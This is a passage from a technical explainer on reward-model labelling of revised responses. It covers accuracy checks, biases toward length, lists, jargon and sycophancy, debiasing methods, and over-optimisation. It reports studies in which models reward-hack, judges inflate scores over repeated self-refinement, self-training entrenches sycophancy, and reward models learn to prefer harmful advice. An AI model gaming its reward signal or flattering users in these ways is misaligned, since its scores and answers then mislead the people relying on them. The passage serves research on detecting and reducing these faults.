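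Human raters then compare the two versions without knowing which is the draft, what the critique recommended or how the reward model scored them. The order should be random, and the raters need a "no clear difference" option. Several people should rate at least some of the same pairs. Wang, He and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 45.6 percent of pairs in MultiPref, a public dataset. If two qualified raters agree only 75 percent of the time, a reward model that agrees with them 72 percent of the time does nearly as well as another person would.

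The next step is to calculate accuracy separately for each range of margins. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for a measured accuracy p on n pairs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the invented example below, raters judged 200 pairs in each range. The first column of figures comes from the earlier model of a noisy scorer, in which 638 of 1,000 revisions outscored their drafts.

| Margin | Revisions in the full dataset | Raters preferred the revision | 95% interval |
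|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 276 | 58% | 51–65% |
| 1 to 2 | 218 | 75% | 69–81% |
| Above 2 | 144 | 87% | 82–92% |

To estimate how accurate the labels would be at a given threshold, the developer weights the accuracy in each range by that range's share of the full dataset. The labels would be right about 70 percent of the time with a threshold of 0 and about 80 percent with a threshold of 1. An unweighted average of the three percentages would give 73 percent for the threshold of 0, which is too high because large margins are less common.

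With 50 pairs per range, an accuracy of 75 percent would have a confidence interval of about 63 to 87 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre reward model from a good one. Reliably detecting a difference between 70 and 80 percent accuracy takes about 290 pairs in each group.

Developers should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure its accuracy on the rest, because the threshold that looks best on any sample does so partly by luck. *CLM-as-a-Judge* set all its thresholds on 30 percent of the items and used the other 70 percent for evaluation.

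Ordinary pairs may include few bad revisions, so the developer should add some controls:

- Exact copies of drafts should get a margin of zero, apart from tiny numerical differences. A larger margin points to a fault in the pipeline, such as cutting off one of the texts.
- Harmless rewrites, with a few synonyms or a reordered list, should rarely pass the threshold. The share that passes estimates how often the rule rewards change for its own sake.
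- Deliberately worsened revisions should score below their drafts. A developer could change a correct figure, remove a required detail or undo an expert's edit.

If a reward model labels 12 of 200 worsened revisions "better", its measured error rate is 6 percent, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percent. Even if it mislabels none of the 200, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 1,500 wrong labels per 100,000 worsened revisions.

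For a language-model judge, Norman and colleagues recommend running every comparison in both orders, repeating the test at least three times and reporting kappa. They also advise using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

These checks apply to margins. A fixed cut-off needs a separate test across prompts, for the reasons Poolwise showed. Developers should also repeat the checks when they change the model that writes the revisions, because URM's error rate on wrong maths solutions ranged from 13 to 52 percent depending on which model wrote them.

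## Biases that revisions can exploit

A model that revises a draft usually adds something, such as a missing step, a caveat, a list or a politer opening. Reward models tend to overrate several of these additions whether or not they help, so scoring errors often favour the revision over the draft.

The margin then has three parts:

margin = true gain + b × (change in feature) + random error

Suppose a reward model gives a response b undeserved points for each extra hundred words. When a developer compares two independent samples from one model, either is equally likely to be longer, so the length difference averages zero and the bias acts like noise. Revisions are usually longer than their drafts, so the bias favours them on average. If b is 0.5 and revisions add 120 words on average (invented numbers), the average revision gets 0.6 undeserved points, which also makes any margin threshold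 easier to pass. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the average error stays positive.

*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, a blog post, gives a made-up example in which a user asks how to drown a fish and the draft reply is an eight-word joke with a typo. After a critique based on the principle that fish are friends, the revision is 51 words long. It fixes the typo, explains that fish deserve respect and offers further help. Any of these changes could explain a higher score for the revision.

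The post describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini criticised and revised 200 responses that people had rejected in Anthropic's harmlessness data. It used principles drawn from a survey of about 1,000 Americans, and two small reward models scored the results. Scores generally rose after revision. The rise was largest for the principles that an AI should have good qualities and tell the truth, but the differences between principles were fairly small.

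The author warns that GPT-4o-mini's text probably scores well regardless of the principle, for example because it is well formatted. A useful control would have the same model rewrite each response without being given a principle. If scores rose almost as much, most of the original gain would be due to rewriting alone.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. To do this, they built pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature.

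For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. In the jargon example, the model changed a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting also changes an answer in other ways, so they had the model rewrite the exaggerated answer back into a plain one and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

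The researchers calculated skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and the miscalibration rate, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. The miscalibration rate does not measure how well calibrated a score's implied probabilities are.

The four reward models in the study scored the version with lists higher in 89.5 percent of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1 percent. On average, their rankings differed from people's in 39.4 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

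A high skew can match human preferences. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15 percent of the list pairs. Skew also depends on the type of scorer. People chose sycophantic answers about 50 percent of the time, the reward models slightly less often, and three language-model judges about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

All four reward models were trained on the same public set of preference pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its examples. When only one response in a pair used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label, including a weak predictor like jargon.

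The reward models relied on these five features more than people did. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. A revision loop could strengthen this pattern. If a reward model labels jargon-filled revisions "better" and the developer trains the next reward model on those labels, jargon will predict the "better" label more strongly than before.

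### Retraining with exaggerated answers

To reduce the biases, the researchers selected training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show an exaggerated form of that feature and left the chosen response unchanged. They added ordinary comparisons to keep the data varied, then fine-tuned the reward models on the combined data.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
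|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, which suggests that the benchmark would not have revealed the original problem.

The two increases show a risk of always making the exaggerated answer the rejected one: training penalises the feature even when people like it. The reward models already matched people on lists and were slightly stricter than people about sycophancy, so the extra training overcorrected them. Developers should compare a reward model with human judges before deciding which features to train against.

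The same method could work for revisions. A developer could pad a draft with empty caveats, label the original "better" and add the pair to the reward model's training data. But the method corrected length bias only weakly, and length is one of the features that revisions change most.

### Editing the scoring layer

Retraining takes data and compute. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, changed only the last layer of a trained reward model, which computes the score as

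r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers the network produces for a response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers named features in advance, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each one they estimated C, the direction in which h moves as the feature increases, and reduced the weights along it:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

When λ is 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. The researchers chose λ separately for each feature, looking for the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit.

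For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the edits for the highest-ranked features. This step needs responses and scores but no labels, so a developer could run it on unlabelled drafts and revisions. In 89 percent of trials, it chose the same feature with 100 examples as with the full dataset.

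The table gives average accuracy for five reward models on three tests of resistance to superficial features. The middle column is for a version of RRM, an earlier retraining method.

| Test | Original | Retrained with RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, only brings the reward models up to chance. In these pairs, taken from real users' choices, style conflicts with the preferred answer, and the original models picked the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

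Liu and colleagues also used one of the reward models to train language models. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its average response grew from 274 words to 331 with the original scores, but only to 285 with the edited ones. The quality of its responses, as graded by Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 4.24 out of 10 to 4.29 with the original scores and to 4.53 with the edited ones. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the edited scores gave shorter responses of about the same quality. These results are more persuasive than the benchmark gains because they measure what the trained models write, although the judge was another language model. BiasReducer can correct only biases that someone has already identified.

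### Length penalties and lighter edits

A simpler control subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each extra word. The evidence for this kind of correction is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that adding a length correction to DPO-style training did not relieve over-optimisation and might have made it worse, possibly because training that rewards length less can still reward other features, such as a confident tone.

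Length can also be a sign of quality, as it was for the summary refinements that Scheurer and colleagues tested. A length penalty strong enough to discourage padding could also discourage useful detail. Comparing revisions that added similar amounts of text avoids this problem, since length then has little effect on which one scores higher.

Another option is to tell the reviser to change as little as possible, as in *RM-Distiller*. Changing L[0] to L[-1] in a line of code adds only one character, so a length bias would have almost no effect on the label. This is a good argument for minimal edits, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether lighter edits made the labels less biased. Light edits also can't fix some drafts, such as an answer that explains how to steal from a shop, which has to be replaced.

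For larger rewrites, a developer could use the double rewriting from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The reviser would first polish the draft without changing its content, and the reward model would compare the revision with this polished draft. Both texts would then have the reviser's style, so more of the reward margin would come from content. This requires one more generation per pair, and the polishing step could fix the fault the revision was meant to correct.

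### When the loop repeats

A bias that slightly distorts one round of labels can do more damage over many rounds. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring revisions, trains on them and repeats this, each round favours whatever the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but real quality stops improving.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised responses against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores increased.

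When they picked the best of n responses, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the starting model's. The constant α measures how much the optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit declines. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β.

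Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold scores. Penalizing drift from the starting model only acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues used answer length to explain the fall. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is always better. The rule works until optimisation produces answers longer than any in the data. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Repeated revision could have the same effect, since each round may add text to an answer that was already complete.

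The over-trained models in the Constitutional AI project overused reassurance, with lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. That reassurance is irrelevant to the question, but it might comfort someone in distress, and a judge looking for the less harmful of two answers could reasonably prefer the one that includes it.

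The boilerplate appeared in the reinforcement learning stage, but a filter based on the same reward model could select revisions that contain it. Anthropic's researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, spread the labels across 16 principles, and clamped the probabilities. They reported better behaviour but gave no figures for how much each change helped.

More preference data would also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

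√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no real gain and risks making responses worse. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which raises the achievable gain by only about 12 percent. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people.

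New comparisons may be worth more if they cover the responses the model writes now. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β log d). They then calculated what would happen if developers covered the same distance in k equal stages and trained a new reward model for each. The predicted gold score rises by

βd log k

Four stages would add 1.39βd and eight would add 2.08βd, about 50% more. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and the researchers did not test it.

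*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark, in which researchers repeatedly retrained the reward models. Over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, though each round brought a smaller improvement. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Models started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimisation in the early rounds.

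This makes retraining on fresh revisions one of the better-supported remedies, as long as the new labels come from people or another source outside the training loop. If the old reward model supplies the labels, the new one will learn the same biases.

### When the writer and the scorer share flaws

Scores can diverge from quality even when nobody trains a model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays. One instance of the model, the judge, gave feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another, the author, rewrote the essay. They repeated this five times, and three people graded each version using the judge's rubric.

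The judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After editing, the judge's scores were much higher than the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined.

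A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the problem did not come only from using GPT-3.5 as a judge. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human scores for its essays were rising by the end.

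For labelling, this suggests scoring each version in a fresh context, without the critique or earlier drafts. Trained reward models usually work this way already. Keeping the conversation helped in *RM-Distiller*, but that method uses only one round of editing, while the inflation in the essay experiment built up over several rounds.

A model's flaws remain when it judges in a fresh context. Pan and colleagues suggested that an author and judge based on the same model can misread the rubric in the same way, so that the author writes to fit the misreading and the judge rewards it. They did not test an author and judge based on different models.

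Using several reward models is another possible remedy, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports. It works best when the models make different errors. Suppose a revision is no better than its draft, but every reward model in a group has a bias of 0.5 points in its favor, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward models averaged | Chance that the useless revision outscores its draft |
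|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 16 | 98% |

Averaging the scores of several reward models does not remove an error they all share, as was also true of averaging over repeated revisions from one critique. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were all trained on the same preference data, so averaging their scores would probably not have removed a shared bias toward jargon.

### Training a model on its own revisions

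Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training on a model's own revisions or scores makes existing faults worse. They trained models to have one of four faults. Sycophantic models tended to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Reward-hacking models exploited loopholes in tasks. Models with "emergent misalignment" gave harmful answers well beyond the subject of their training. The remaining models relied on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

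In self-refinement, each model wrote a draft and then improved it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the improved version. In self-rewarding, the model scored its own answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the score attached, even when the score was low. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the fault appeared for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The first column of figures is for fine-tuning on a single unrevised answer per prompt.

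| Fault | Unrevised answers | Self-refinement | Self-rewarding | Best answer by an outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +7.8 | +6.0 | +1.5 |
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −11.6 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −5.3 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Misleading cue | +1.2 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +1.7 |

Self-refinement reduced two of the faults but made sycophancy worse. The researchers suggested that sycophancy persists because it is consistent. Sycophantic models praised and agreed with the user in much the same way each time, whereas reward hacking took many forms. A model that rates agreement highly is also unlikely to remove it during revision.

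Results varied widely between runs and depended on the starting model's training and size. Averaged over five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a base Llama 3.1 8B model but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions. Revising the answers of a finished assistant may therefore carry less risk than the table suggests. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points instead of falling.

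The last column is relevant to the advice to use a scorer from another model family. When an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, chose the best of several answers, sycophancy still increased in most runs. The average increase was smaller than with self-refinement, but this method selected answers instead of revising them, so the difference may not come from the scorer. The reward model also shared a base, Llama 3.1 8B, with two of the four models it scored.

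Using a scorer from another model family is still sensible because it avoids errors that come from sharing the writer's weights. It offers less protection if both models learned from similar human preferences, and neither this experiment nor the essay study isolates the effect of changing families.

### Narrow training that spreads

Retraining a reward model can introduce a much worse fault than a bias toward long answers. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. In every pair, the answer labelled better gave plausible but harmful advice, while the other gave sound advice.

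They then tested the reward models on other subjects, including law, home safety and relationships. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. It did so in 86 percent of pairs on these subjects after training on medical advice, and in 97 percent after training on financial advice. The rates were lower on more general questions, such as what the AI would wish for, at 17 and 37 percent across the full set of questions.

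The model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, from 83.8 to 78.5 with the medical data and 79.0 with the financial data. Both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model (77.9), so a developer choosing by that score would have picked either of them over the Qwen-based model, even though they preferred harmful advice.

A revision pipeline could produce similar labels by accident. If a developer used a helpfulness reward model to label pairs of answers to harmful prompts, then retrained another reward model on those labels, many pairs would have a harmful answer marked as better, as in the grocery-store example. But the experiment reversed every pair, so it does not show how many reversed labels it takes to cause the problem. Scattered errors among mostly correct labels are probably much less dangerous.

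The researchers also trained a control version on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better. It still scored sound advice higher in about 90 percent of the test pairs, but the average margin shrank from 37 points to 3. With a margin threshold of 5, a typical pair would have passed before the politeness training and failed afterwards. Developers who fine-tune a reward model on their own revisions therefore need to set the threshold again and test the model on subjects not in the new data.
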